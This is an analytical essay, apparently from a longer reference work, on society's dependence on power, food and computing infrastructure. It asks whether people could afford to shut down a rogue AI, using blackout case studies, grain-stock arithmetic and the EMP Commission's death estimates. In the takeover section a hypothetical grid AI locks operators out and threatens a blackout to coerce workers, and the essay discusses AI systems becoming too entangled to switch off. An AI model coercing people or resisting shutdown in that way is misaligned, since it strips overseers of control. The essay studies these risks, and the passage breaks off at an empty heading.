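# Human dependence on technological infrastructure and the feasibility of resisting an AI takeover

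## How people depend on machines and AI depends on people

Modern societies depend on electricity, industrial supply chains and computer networks, and people who go without these for long enough fall ill, go hungry and eventually die. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on the same infrastructure, which human workers build and repair. Anyone who worries that an AI system could escape human control therefore needs to ask whether people could survive shutting this infrastructure down, and whether AI systems could keep running without human workers.

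### A grid that its operators no longer trust

Imagine a city where an AI system balances the power grid. Grids store little electricity, so power stations must match the city's consumption second by second. Most of the supply comes from rotating machines, which on the American grid hold a frequency of 60 hertz (cycles per second), as AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* explains. If consumption exceeds supply, the machines slow down, the frequency falls, and protective switches cut off whole districts before equipment breaks. The AI forecasts demand, sends commands to power stations and batteries, and decides which transformers the repair crews visit first. One morning, the operators find a series of commands in the logs that nobody requested or can explain.

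If a city switches off the AI that helps balance its power grid, it loses the AI's forecasts and frequent small corrections but still has its power stations, wires and fuel. To keep the lights on, it needs staff who can balance the grid the older way, with simpler automatic controls, telephone calls to power stations and a wide margin of spare generation. If the city let those staff go years ago, switching off the AI may cause a blackout.

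Now suppose the operators and line crews leave instead. The AI can keep sending commands successfully for a while, but it cannot splice a cable. The US grid has 642,000 miles of high-voltage line, 6.3 million miles of distribution line and 60 to 80 million distribution transformers, according to Department of Energy figures in R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*. Storms, heat and falling trees constantly damage parts of it. Eventually a fault reaches the substation that feeds the AI's data centre. The backup generators then run until they are out of fuel, and no one delivers more.

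This case goes beyond current practice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025), a white paper from the main Texas grid operator, describes machine learning as decision support, in which software recommends actions for a person to take. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that American utilities use AI mostly for jobs such as forecasting demand and ranking maintenance work. But utilities are being drawn towards wider use. The American Public Power Association quotes a white paper on how control room work requires ever more attention and abstract reasoning, which leads many operators to consider AI. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes federal money for tools that would manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

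The distrust has some basis. An expert whom Wilden quotes thinks most utilities could not reconstruct "what an AI system read, what it did and why". That is one person's judgement, but it fits Wilden's wider finding that outputs nobody can audit are holding back deployment. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and warned of "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

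### Measuring dependence

One party's dependence on another is the harm it would suffer if the other's service stopped, given its substitutes, its reserves and the time it needs to adapt. Each of these can be measured, at least roughly, and invented numbers for the city illustrate how they combine.

Suppose a city is drawing 1,000 megawatts when operators shut down the AI that runs its grid. A skeleton crew working by hand can safely supply 800 megawatts (the substitute), and batteries can supply the other 200 for two hours (the reserve). Bringing in enough retired staff to serve everyone takes ten hours (the time to adapt). The city is therefore short a fifth of its power for eight hours. If the crew rotates the cuts evenly, each district loses power for a little over an hour and a half.

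Without the skeleton crew, the same batteries have to carry the whole city. They can do this for at most 24 minutes, and then everyone is without power for more than nine hours. If adapting takes ten weeks instead of ten hours because nobody alive remembers how the manual desk worked, the harm depends on how long people can survive without electricity. The AI does the same job in each case, so the city's dependence on it varies with what else the city has kept, such as a skeleton crew and knowledge of the manual desk.

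A related measure is endurance time, which is how long a person, city or machine can keep working after an input stops before suffering serious or irreversible harm. Reserves lengthen it. The most important factor is usually whether endurance time is longer than the time needed to adapt.

The same measures apply to the AI. If the crews leave, the harm is that its hardware stops and stays stopped. Its substitutes are other workers, or robots if any exist that can do the job. Its reserves are diesel, spare servers and spare transformers, and its time to adapt is the time needed to get machines that can do the repairs. These needs extend far beyond one city, because the AI production chain (everything needed to run and replace AI hardware) includes mines, chip factories, cooling and transport as well as power and repair. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside,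 2023) notes that AI development relies on high-end chips that only a few actors can afford in sufficient quantity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also counts infrastructure and help from people among the resources that limit what a clever system can accomplish. An AI would stop depending on people only once it and its machines could do all this work themselves.

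The two kinds of dependence differ in how quickly a loss takes effect. Losing the system that balances electricity supply and demand can disrupt a city within minutes, while a data centre with a steady power supply could keep running for much longer without technicians.

### How one failure becomes several

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure quickly endangers life or public order, such as power, water, food distribution, communications and payments. Some definitions are narrower. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) quotes one based on damage to defence and national security. The broader definition is more useful for describing how people depend on infrastructure for everyday needs, such as buying food during a blackout.

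These systems are interdependent, in that one system's output is another's input. The city's data centre needs electricity from the grid, and the grid needs commands from the data centre. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) is the classic statement of this idea, and its examples include the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite. Later work sorts the links by kind. *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* (Petit and Lewis, 2016) calls a link physical when resources or equipment pass along it and cyber when data does. Geographic links come from a shared location, such as a flood plain. Logical links run through human decisions, and Petit and Lewis complain that analysts tend to neglect them. A logical link would arise, for example, if operators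 abandoned a working system because they had stopped trusting it.

Spain's blackout on 28 April 2025 showed how one failure can cause others. At 12:33 the country's grid disconnected from the European network and the whole Iberian Peninsula lost power. Telecommunications failed next, and in many areas did not return until two hours after the electricity did. Payments then dropped, with card transactions down about 55 per cent from a comparable day and transfers through Bizum, a mobile payment service, down more than 75 per cent. The figures come from a Spanish central bank study, *The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain's Payment Systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025).

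Cremades and colleagues attribute most of the fall in retail payments to sales that never took place. Many shops shut because their tills and weighing scales had no electricity, while the central clearing system kept running throughout. A chain of failures from power to telecoms to payments therefore doesn't explain the whole drop. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish propagation, where one service's failure brings down another, from common-mode failure, where a shared weakness brings down several at once. The difference determines which precautions work. A second telecoms provider is good protection against trouble at the first, but late that afternoon in Spain the primary and alternative channels had problems at the same time.

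The blackout also shows how much backup power can vary within one service. Cash machines typically had batteries for 10 to 20 minutes, enough to shut down properly, and fewer than 4 per cent had another source of power. Card terminals could last about 24 hours in normal use, longer than the blackout, but were of little use where the shop had no power or the network was down. Big retailers with generators did much better, and some could approve payments offline using the chip in the card.

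Cash is the only current means of payment that works without equipment, electricity or the internet, according to *How do we pay when the power goes out?* (González Constán, 2026). It served as a fallback, meaning a tested way to deliver an essential service without the system that normally delivers it. People could fall back on cash because most of them still used it, with 57 per cent of people in Spain paying in cash every day in 2025.

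### Three layers, and what "cannot" means

People depend on machines at three layers: electricity and industry, computing and networks, and AI systems themselves. A failure in the bottom layer generally disables the upper ones, as when Spain's blackout in April 2025 cut phone service, but the upper layers can also fail on their own. IEEE ComSoc's *España hit with major telecom blackout after power outage April 28th* recounts a separate outage on 20 May, three weeks after the blackout, when all of Spain's major mobile operators lost service and the emergency number 112 stopped working in several areas. The outage also disrupted digital payments, as the blackout had. Finextra's *Spanish mobile networks go dark* discusses it alongside the offline card systems that Norway and Denmark had already introduced, which help when the network fails but not when the payment terminal has no power.

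The claim "we cannot switch it off" may be true of one layer and false of another. It is close to true of the bottom layer, because cutting electricity to a whole country for months would cause enormous loss of life. Closing down every data centre and network would leave the power stations standing, but it would stop payments, phones and much of the control equipment that power stations now use. Halting one AI model while the computers around it keep running could do very little harm; in the city with a skeleton crew, it causes an hour and a half of darkness.

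AI stays separate from the infrastructure beneath it only if people keep it separate. Once nobody can balance the grid without the AI, shutting down the model also cuts off the electricity, so people come to depend on the AI as they already do on the grid.

Saying that people "cannot" turn off an AI system can also mean two different things. They may be technically unable to, because they lack the password or because copies are running somewhere they cannot reach. Or they may be able to but unwilling to accept the consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the second case, imagining AI systems so enmeshed in power grids that people will not accept the loss of reliability from turning them off. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an organisation can have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system and still have no workable alternative to it.

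### Takeover, rogue AI and shutdown

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future and people cannot regain it, whether or not anyone dies. Discussions often fail to distinguish between extinction, violent seizure of control and gradual loss of influence, but dependence matters differently in each.

Extinction has the strictest definition. Sienicki and Sienicki define it as no living member of *Homo sapiens* remaining, so a disaster that killed billions would not count if some people survived. A violent seizure of control need not kill most people, and might require keeping them alive. In the city example, the AI locks the operators out and threatens a blackout unless the crews keep working. Gradual loss of influence needs no attack. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "a gradual slide into dependence", in which people hand over functions one by one for convenience and eventually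 lose the knowledge needed to take them back. In the city, dispatchers retire and nobody replaces them, until the council still has the right to dismiss the AI but has no one who could run the grid the next day.

Sienicki and Sienicki consider delegation to AI a takeover when people can no longer reverse it in practice. An AI could also help to destroy a civilisation without gaining control of anything, which would not be a takeover.

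A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of its developers and users. The AI in the city may be rogue, but the operators' only evidence so far is some strange log entries. A software fault or an intruder with a stolen password could also have produced them, and if there was an intruder, the AI might just be following the intruder's instructions. The operators may have to decide what to do before they know which explanation is right.

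Shutdown means stopping an AI system by halting its software, cutting its power or network, or disabling its hardware. Its scope must be specified, since it could cover one model, one data centre, or every large computer in a country. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. Halting the city's model does not recall commands it has already sent or stop a second copy on a neighbouring utility's servers. The shutdown cost is the harm that the shutdown itself causes to people, apart from anything the AI does.

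Two arguments start from these dependences and reach opposite conclusions about who holds the stronger position.

The first is that society would depend on AI too much to switch it off. As AI systems take over critical infrastructure and people lose the skills to run it themselves, a shutdown would cut off services that people need to live, so they would tolerate a dangerous system rather than stop it.

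Another argument is that an AI that destroyed humanity, or just the industries that support it, would soon stop running, because it depends on human labour for its chips, electricity and repairs.

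## How long people can live without electricity and industry

The harm from a shutdown depends on which layer it reaches and how long it lasts. In the worst case, it reaches the bottom layer, and a whole country or the whole world permanently loses electricity. This has never happened, so the evidence comes from regional blackouts that ended, models of farming without industry, and estimates that witnesses have given to the US Congress.

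### The first hours and days

Water and telephones can fail within hours. American utilities commonly keep about a day's supply of water in raised tanks and reservoirs. Once those are empty, the taps run dry unless generators power the pumps. Upper floors lose water sooner because they rely on electric pumps in the building. Even so, homes that lose electricity can still have water. When Typhoon Faxai hit the region around Tokyo in September 2019, about 934,000 households lost electricity but only about 140,000 lost water, as Yang and colleagues report. Crews in Chiba Prefecture needed about two weeks to restore both fully.

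Phone networks have batteries and some generators for backup power. After Hurricane Katrina, the US communications regulator adopted a rule requiring eight hours of backup power at mobile masts and 24 hours at telephone exchanges, but it never took effect. Hospitals are better prepared. American accreditation standards require them to plan for 96 hours without outside support, though the plan can be to close wards or move patients rather than to store four days of fuel. Yang and colleagues note that hospitals may have to cut back or shut when power, water and communications fail. Patients on ventilators at home have only the machines' batteries, which last a few hours.

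Fuel becomes the main constraint after a few days. Filling stations use electric pumps to lift petrol from underground tanks, and the pipelines that supply them also need electricity, as Weiss and Weiss (2019) explain in *An assessment of threats to the American power grid*. Hospital generators, water pumps, ambulances and food lorries must share the remaining fuel. Nuclear power stations also need diesel to cool their fuel when the grid is down, and their emergency generators would run out of it after seven days, according to congressional testimony in Energy Skeptic's *EMP Commission estimates nationwide blackout lasting 1 year could kill up to 9 of 10 Americans*.

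Emergency planners often assume that a supermarket holds about three days of stock, and panic buying empties the shelves sooner. Weiss and Weiss estimate that American regional warehouses hold about 30 days' supply of perishable food, but most of it would spoil without refrigeration.

Sewage is more dangerous than empty shelves. Many cities pump it uphill through small stations that can overflow within hours of losing power, and treatment plants stop too. According to Weiss and Weiss, people can survive only three or four days without water. Most cities have a river, lake or canal nearby, so few people would die of thirst, but many would drink dirty water. Weiss and Weiss expect outbreaks of diseases such as cholera, and doubt that people would have the fuel to boil the water.

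The EMP Commission, a panel that Congress set up to study electromagnetic pulses, also estimates that people can live for one to two months without food, but have trouble thinking after five days and cannot function after two weeks. An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a burst of energy, for example from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere, that can wreck electronics and power equipment. Some people have proposed using one as a last resort against a rogue AI. The two-week figure seems too pessimistic, since hunger strikers often stay on their feet for longer, but hunger still limits the time people have to adapt. Someone who has to learn to farm by hand, or walk 200 miles to where the grain is, needs to start while they can still do hard physical work.

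### Blackouts that ended

The longest large blackout in recent American history followed Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in September 2017. The storm severely damaged 80 per cent of the power system, and after a month crews had restored less than 20 per cent of the island's electricity, according to Yang and colleagues. The last customers waited about 11 months for power. The island's government first counted 64 deaths, but researchers it commissioned at George Washington University later estimated 2,975 excess deaths by February 2018. A Harvard-led team surveyed households and estimated about 4,600 by the end of 2017, with a very wide margin of error. Respondents blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care.

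By the middle estimate, the hurricane and its aftermath killed about nine in every 10,000 Puerto Ricans. Some of them would have died even if the power had stayed on, because wind and floods also kill people and block roads.

In Texas in February 2021, extreme cold froze power stations and gas equipment just as demand for heating surged. Operators cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses to keep the grid from collapsing, and the cuts lasted nearly three days. More than 14 million people had trouble with their water supply. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, about two thirds of them to cold. A blackout of the same length in mild weather would probably have killed far fewer people.

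The Iberian blackout of April 2025 shows how much the length of an outage matters. Spain and Portugal together have nearly 60 million people, about twice as many as Texas. Grid operators restored almost all supply within about 16 hours, and press reports linked roughly eight deaths to the outage, several from generator fumes or candle fires. The weather was mild, and most people got their water and phones back before they ran out of food or medicine.

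Outages can also cause shortages far from the power lines. Yang and colleagues describe how a 2008 ice storm in southern China stranded about 5.8 million people at railway stations and led to food shortages and rising prices in 11 provinces. Direct economic losses reached 156 billion yuan.

These numbers can't be scaled up to a global blackout, because the places that lost power got help from places that still had it. Puerto Rico received food, fuel, generators and repair crews after Hurricane Maria, and Spain restarted part of its grid with power from France and Morocco. If every country lost power, none could rescue the others, and far more people would reach the later stages of a blackout, when stored food and clean water run out. Applying Puerto Rico's death rate after Maria to the world's population gives about 7.5 million deaths, which would underestimate the toll of a global blackout.

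Repairs would slow down for the same reason. High-voltage transformers, which let electricity travel long distances, are mostly custom-built. Weiss and Weiss give a lead time of 12 to 24 months for one made in the United States and almost three years for one from overseas, where Americans buy 85 per cent of theirs. They name Germany and South Korea as the only countries that produce them for export. In a global blackout, these lead times would be longer because the factories would have no power.

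Even a large blackout can be short if it leaves equipment intact. In March 1989 a solar storm brought down Quebec's grid in 93 seconds and left six million people without power for nine hours. Weiss and Weiss think the speed of the collapse probably saved the transformers, because the grid went down before they could overheat. A government that deliberately switched off a grid and kept its equipment and staff could try to restore power within hours or days, whereas a government whose transformers had burned out might wait years.

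### How many days of food are there?

Food stocks set the next limit, and a rough estimate of how long they last takes one division:

days of food = stocks ÷ daily use

The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) expects the world to have 979.9 million tonnes of cereals in store at the end of the 2026/27 season, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's report *ФАО вновь повысила прогноз запасов зерновых на конец сезона* (2026). FAO puts use over the season at 2,974 million tonnes, or about 8.15 million tonnes a day. At that rate, the stocks would last about 120 days.

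That figure counts the grain left just before new harvests come in, so the true amount is higher at most times of year. It also gives feeding pigs and making ethanol the same priority as feeding people. According to FAO's *Food Outlook* (2025), people eat about 547 million of the 803 million tonnes of wheat the world uses each year. The corresponding figures are 234 million out of 1,574 million tonnes for maize, barley and other coarse grains, and 442 million out of 552 million for rice. Altogether, people eat about 1,220 million tonnes of grain directly, a little over 40 per cent of what the world uses.

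The stocks would therefore last much longer if no grain went to animal feed or biofuel. But people would then lose meat, milk and eggs, and probably much of their fruit and vegetables, so they would need to eat more grain. Grain provides roughly 3,400 kilocalories per kilogram, so an adult ration of 2,100 kilocalories a day takes about 0.62 kilograms. For 8.3 billion people, that comes to 5.1 million tonnes a day.

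| How the world uses its grain | Million tonnes a day | Days until stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| As now, including animal feed and fuel | 8.15 | 120 |
| Only what people now eat directly | 3.35 | about 290 |
| People eat nothing but grain, 2,100 kilocalories each | 5.1 | about 190 |
| Transport moves half as much as now | 4.07 | about 240 |

The last row shows why days of food can mislead. Halving transport doubles the number of days from 120 to 240 because undelivered grain stays in the store, but people are no better off. If we assume for simplicity that all grain has to travel by lorry, train or ship, half the transport would deliver 4.07 million tonnes a day. If all of it went to people who had nothing else to eat, they would average about 1,670 kilocalories a day, about a fifth below the ration. Households next to a full grain store need no lorries, so the whole shortage would fall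 on the cities.

Grain already piles up in exporting countries when transport fails. FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) attributes much of this season's rise in stocks to Russia and Ukraine, where disrupted exports have caused wheat to accumulate. That wheat counts towards the world's 120 days of stocks even though importers cannot get it.

The United States has unusually large food reserves. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, calculated how long they would feed the country if all crops died overnight. He assumed that Americans cut waste, ate an average of 2,100 kilocalories a day and stopped using edible crops for livestock and fuel. Food would last 21 to 22 months if the crops died in September, before the maize and soybean harvests, and almost 70 months if they died in December.

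Most of the September reserve is stored crops, which would last 617 days after allowing for waste and spoilage. Stored meat, dairy and eggs would add 24 days. Live chickens, pigs and cattle could provide another 165 days of food, but Richards counts only 44 of those days because people would have to slaughter, process and store the animals in time.

Richards assumes that industry is undamaged in this scenario, so trains, mills and freezers all work. In a blackout, Americans would have the same maize and soybeans but little power or fuel to move, grind and cook them. The result therefore shows that a large country can have enough calories for well over a year, but not that people in New York could get them.

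### Harvests without factories

A farmer with diesel and fertiliser in stock can finish the current season, but will have trouble once those supplies run out and can't be replaced. Seed is also a problem, at least for farmers who grow hybrid maize, because saved hybrid seed yields less the following year.

A few companies and countries supply many of these inputs. Four companies account for nearly two thirds of world agrochemical sales and about half of seed sales, according to an FAO report summarised in ABC Color's *Producir más alimentos no basta para acabar con el hambre* (2026). Four countries mine 79 per cent of the world's potash, a fertiliser ingredient, according to 24.kg's *Длинный путь от поля до тарелки*, which cites the same report. Farmers react to shortages before supplies run out. FAO says South African farmers may plant about 10 per cent less maize for the 2027 harvest because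 inputs have become expensive and the El Niño weather pattern has raised the risk of a poor season.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how far crop yields would fall if a worldwide failure of electricity grids, from a cause such as a solar storm or a coordinated cyberattack, halted the production of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. The study covers maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which supply 57 per cent of the calories in the human diet.

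Their method compares places that farm differently today. They divided the world's cropland into squares about nine kilometres across at the equator and collected data on each one's yields, nitrogen fertiliser, manure, pesticides, irrigation, climate and soil. No map of farm machinery existed at that scale, so they inferred machinery use from how farmers till the soil. They then fitted a regression model that relates yield to all these factors at once. To simulate the disaster, they reduced the industrial inputs in the model and recorded how far the predicted yields fell.

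They split the aftermath into two phases:

| Phase | Industrial inputs | Loss of yield, depending on the crop |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Farmers ration remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticides | 15 to 37 per cent |
| Year 2 onwards | All stocks are gone | 35 to 48 per cent |

Soybeans do better than the other three crops in the first year, but all four lose much of their yield from the second year on. Soybeans also take nitrogen from the air, which would help keep fields fertile without factory-made fertiliser.

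Losses also vary widely by region. Parts of Europe, the Americas, India, China and Indonesia could lose up to 75 per cent of their yields, while most African countries would lose much less because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs. An earlier version of the work, Mörsdorf's thesis *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (2021), put losses at 10 to 30 per cent in the first year and 34 to 43 per cent later. The estimates for later losses changed less between the two versions than those for the first year.

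These estimates are probably too optimistic, especially for rich countries. Moersdorf and colleagues left out improved crop varieties because they had no good worldwide data on them, and they say this probably makes the losses look smaller. Their method also has a weakness that more data would not fix. Fields farmed by hand today have people nearby who know how to do it, along with tools, seed suited to the place and often oxen, all of which a field in Iowa lacks. If the farmer there runs out of diesel, the yield per hectare matters less than how many hectares anyone can plant and harvest.

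Moersdorf and colleagues cite earlier exploratory research by their co-author Denkenberger, which suggested that yields could fall to preindustrial levels. Denkenberger and his colleagues argued that there could still be enough food for everyone if people ate the crops now fed to livestock, wasted less food and planted more land.

FAO's figures allow a rough check of this. The world grows about 3,000 million tonnes of cereals a year. Cutting that by 35 to 48 per cent leaves 1,560 to 1,950 million tonnes, while the all-grain ration of 2,100 kilocalories needs about 1,870 million. The reduced harvest would supply 83 to 104 per cent of the ration, before farmers set aside seed for next year. Soybeans, potatoes, cassava, fish and grazing animals would add to it. So the world might just about feed everyone if farmers kept planting the same area and the food were distributed almost perfectly.

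Sharing out the food would be very hard. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) put the yield losses from the second phase into a model of world trade. They assumed that each country's exports would fall by the same percentage as its yield. In the model, most countries lose between a quarter and a half of their food imports.

The rule is generous to importing countries. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes, eats 80 and exports 20. If its harvest falls to 70 tonnes, the model still has it exporting 14, even though the whole harvest would no longer cover the 80 tonnes its people used to eat. A real government would probably ban exports. The model also leaves out the wider effects of losing industry, such as ports and ships having no fuel, so importing countries could easily lose much more than half.

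### Cities, farming regions and small groups

People in cities depend on others to pump their water, remove their sewage and bring their food, and a blackout would leave them in need of all three within days. Leaving the city would help only those who found a place that had food and clean water and would take them in.

Living near farms helps, but how much depends on the kind of farm. Nearly 40 per cent of Americans lived on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do today, according to Weiss and Weiss. A large maize farm in Iowa may have enough grain in its silos to keep a town alive for months, but almost no way to plant the next crop once its diesel runs out. A smallholder in Malawi who farms with a hoe has far less grain but can plant again next season. About 841 million people worked in agriculture in 2020, and many of them farm largely by hand. They would still suffer, because they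 buy medicine, tools and some fertiliser, but their endurance time is probably much longer than that of people in cities.

A small group with land could in principle feed itself. A family of five living on the grain ration eats about 1.1 tonnes a year. If it harvests two tonnes per hectare without machinery, it needs a little over half a hectare, plus some for seed. Surviving until the first harvest is harder, because that could be most of a year away. A family that starts in autumn with a week's food needs food that other people have stored to last until summer.

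Richards considers a harsher case, in which no plants grow at all. His most promising replacement is edible bacteria that feed on natural gas. Producing enough for all Americans would take about 16 per cent of the country's annual gas output, 6 per cent of its electricity and around $530 billion worth of factories, so a village without power could not use this method. One option he discusses for isolated people and small groups without national infrastructure is growing mushrooms on wood, but this takes 15 to 25 times as much wood per calorie as the industrial process that turns wood into sugar. He estimates that even the whole American fishing fleet, fishing harder for a year, could add only about one month of food for the country.

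If only electricity were lost, plants would keep growing and small groups would have much better options than these. But they would lack time, tools and knowledge, and countries where most people have left farming would be least able to supply any of the three.

### Would nine in ten Americans die?

According to the most famous estimate, a long blackout would kill up to 90 per cent of Americans within a year. People usually attribute this estimate to the EMP Commission, but its origins are less certain.

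The passage that Weiss and Weiss quote from the commission's 2008 report predicts that "many people will die" if large parts of the grid stay down for long, but gives no percentage. William Graham, the commission's chairman, gave no estimate in his 2004 testimony either. At another hearing, according to The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, Lowell Wood, a physicist on the commission, said that the commission expected tens of millions of deaths after more than a year without power, "perhaps a great deal more".

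The closest thing to a calculation came at a House hearing in July 2008. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described *One Second After*, a novel in which 90 per cent of Americans are dead a year after an EMP attack, and asked Graham whether this was realistic. Graham replied that it was in the correct range, because the country could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of its population at the time, as a basically rural economy.

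Other witnesses then repeated the figure with more confidence. According to Power Magazine, R. James Woolsey, a former director of the Central Intelligence Agency, told a Senate committee that there were two estimates, two thirds of the population and 90 per cent, and that the 2008 report dealt with them briefly. Peter Vincent Pry, who served on the commission, gave the 90 per cent figure to a House subcommittee, according to Security Magazine's *Experts Warn of EMP Disaster*. Weiss and Weiss trace the claim to Pry's statement to another House hearing in May 2015. In the version that Energy Skeptic reproduces, the commission "estimates" that a year-long blackout "could kill up to 9 of 10 Americans".

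A later declassified report, which the Washington Examiner covered in *New EMP warning*, dropped the "up to" and said that nine in ten Americans would die. Another declassified report, which the same newspaper covered in *EMP Commission warns 'blackout' of electricity, food, water*, said only that millions would probably die.

Weiss and Weiss looked for a published model behind the 90 per cent figure but found none, and they could not confirm a primary source. Their finding is more credible because they take the danger of a long blackout very seriously and want the government to prepare for one.

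Graham's argument gives a reason to expect a terrible death toll, but it doesn't support 90 per cent within a year. It concerns how many people the country could feed in the long run, not how many would starve in the first 12 months, while they still have stocks to eat. The long-run number also looks too low. About 50 million people lived in the United States in 1880, before farms had tractors or factory-made nitrogen fertiliser, and the country was exporting wheat. Wood reasonably answers that Americans today lack the horses and mules that pulled ploughs in the 1880s. He thinks they would miss the harvest and starve the following winter.

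But Richards's figures suggest that Americans could miss a whole harvest and still have enough food in the country. Even in September, they have enough for 21 to 22 months if they ration it strictly and stop feeding it to animals. For 90 per cent to die within a year, people would have to be unable to get most of this food, or disease and violence would have to kill them before hunger did.

About 80 per cent of Americans live in areas that the census classes as urban. Even if all of them died, half of everyone else would also have to die for the death toll to reach 90 per cent. A toll that high would require nearly all attempts to move grain to cities, or people to grain, to fail for a year, and huge numbers of people to die in small towns near rivers and silos.

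The estimate also assumes that the whole country loses power for a year, and experts disagree about whether even an EMP attack could cause that. Weiss and Weiss compare three studies of how the slow part of a pulse would affect transformers. One predicted little damage, another predicted the collapse of the entire American grid, and a third, from a research institute funded by electricity companies, predicted damage to only a few scattered transformers. A 2013 report for the insurance market Lloyd's put 20 to 40 million Americans at risk of outages from a solar storm, with the longest lasting one to two years. That would be a catastrophe, but most of the country would still have power and could send help.

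Even so, most people in a big city would not survive a year without electricity. Without clean water, sewage treatment, insulin or food deliveries, tens of millions of deaths seem plausible, and a complete breakdown of order could push the number much higher. The 90 per cent figure is best treated as a guess at the worst case. Much would depend on the first two or three weeks, while lorries and trains still had some fuel and people were still strong enough to travel. Far more people would live if officials used that time to bring maize and soybeans to the cities and keep some water pumps running, rather than waiting for the power to return.

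## The argument that society could not afford to switch AI off

Tens of millions of people could die if a large country lost its electricity for a year, so a government would be very reluctant to cut the power to stop a dangerous AI system. Some writers think people will eventually be just as reluctant to switch off the AI alone, a worry that predates computers.

### Butler, Forster and Kaczynski

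Samuel Butler called for a war to the death against machines in "Darwin among the Machines", a New Zealand newspaper article that he later developed into the novel *Erewhon* (1872). He expected readers to reply that such a war was impossible, and answered that this would only prove that people were already the machines' servants.

In the novel, a traveller reaches a country that has banned machinery and reads the treatise that persuaded its people, "The Book of the Machines". Its fictional author thinks "man must suffer terribly on ceasing to benefit the machines". He claims that people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost every tool and all knowledge of how to make more. He therefore rules out destroying all machines, and recommends destroying as many as people can do without before they become more dependent. His readers scrap everything invented in the previous 271 years, but only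 after a civil war that is said to have killed half the population.

Butler was at least partly joking, but his fictional author makes two serious points: the harm from a shutdown depends on how much people switch off, and it grows the longer they wait.

In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined people living alone in underground rooms, where one worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. The authorities abolish the respirators people need to breathe on the surface, and few people mind because few want to go there. Workers become so specialised that nobody alive understands the whole Machine. Then the music develops gasping noises, the artificial fruit goes mouldy and the bath water stinks. People complain at first, then get used to the faults. Eventually the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, needs repair itself. When the communication system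 fails worldwide, people crowd into the tunnels and scream for respirators.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the Machine breaks down without anyone deciding to shut it off, when people are least able to live without it. This is a problem for the argument that a dangerous system should be kept running because stopping it would do too much harm. If the system can also break down by itself, keeping it running may only postpone the harm, which may be greater when it comes.

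The best-known modern version appears in Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He saw some merit in its reasoning, but was dismayed to learn that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski expected people to drift into dependence on machines, rather than hand over power on purpose or have it seized. They would accept more and more of the machines' decisions because those decisions worked better than their own. Eventually society would be too complex for people to run without the machines, and "turning them off would amount to suicide".

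Kaczynski treats "the machines" as a single thing that is either on or off, but losing all electricity, all computers or one AI model would have very different effects. Losing one model would resemble suicide only if nothing else could do its work.

### How entanglement is supposed to happen

Hendrycks and colleagues, in their 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, describe how businesses could drift into dependence on AI. In their scenario, people start by letting AI systems draft their emails. Companies then automate whole departments, and their competitors copy them to keep up. As AI systems increasingly deal with one another, business moves too fast for people to follow, which gives people another reason to hand over decisions.

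They also describe obstacles to a shutdown that are unrelated to essential services. Some people may object because they are attached to AI companions, and others because they believe AI systems deserve rights. Competition may also favour systems that are hard to remove, even if no system plans this. If one scheduling program produces plans that a person could run by hand, and another produces better plans that only the program can run, a company will probably buy the second and later find that it can't get rid of it.

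*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "irreversible entanglement" for a situation in which people can no longer separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse, and have lost the skills to take charge again. A country that removed AI from its military would also be weaker than rivals that kept it, even if all its soldiers still remembered how to work without AI.

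*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reviews the distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines people's control over it, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Entanglement is passive, but it would make active loss of control much harder to deal with because people would have fewer ways to respond.

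The rest of *Superintelligence Strategy* is hard to reconcile with its account of entanglement. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states deter each other from reckless AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, using methods from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and they consider such sabotage relatively easy. That may be true of a project that nobody relies on yet, but attacking a data centre that also supports hospitals and payments would hurt the public. The paper also urges states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI, which is how entanglement is supposed to begin.

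The argument depends on four claims:

1. Organisations that delegate work to AI do better, so others follow.
2. People then lose the skills to do the work themselves, and organisations scrap the older systems.
3. The cost of a shutdown therefore rises.
4. Decision-makers who face that cost refuse to shut the AI down, or wait too long.

### Do people lose their skills?

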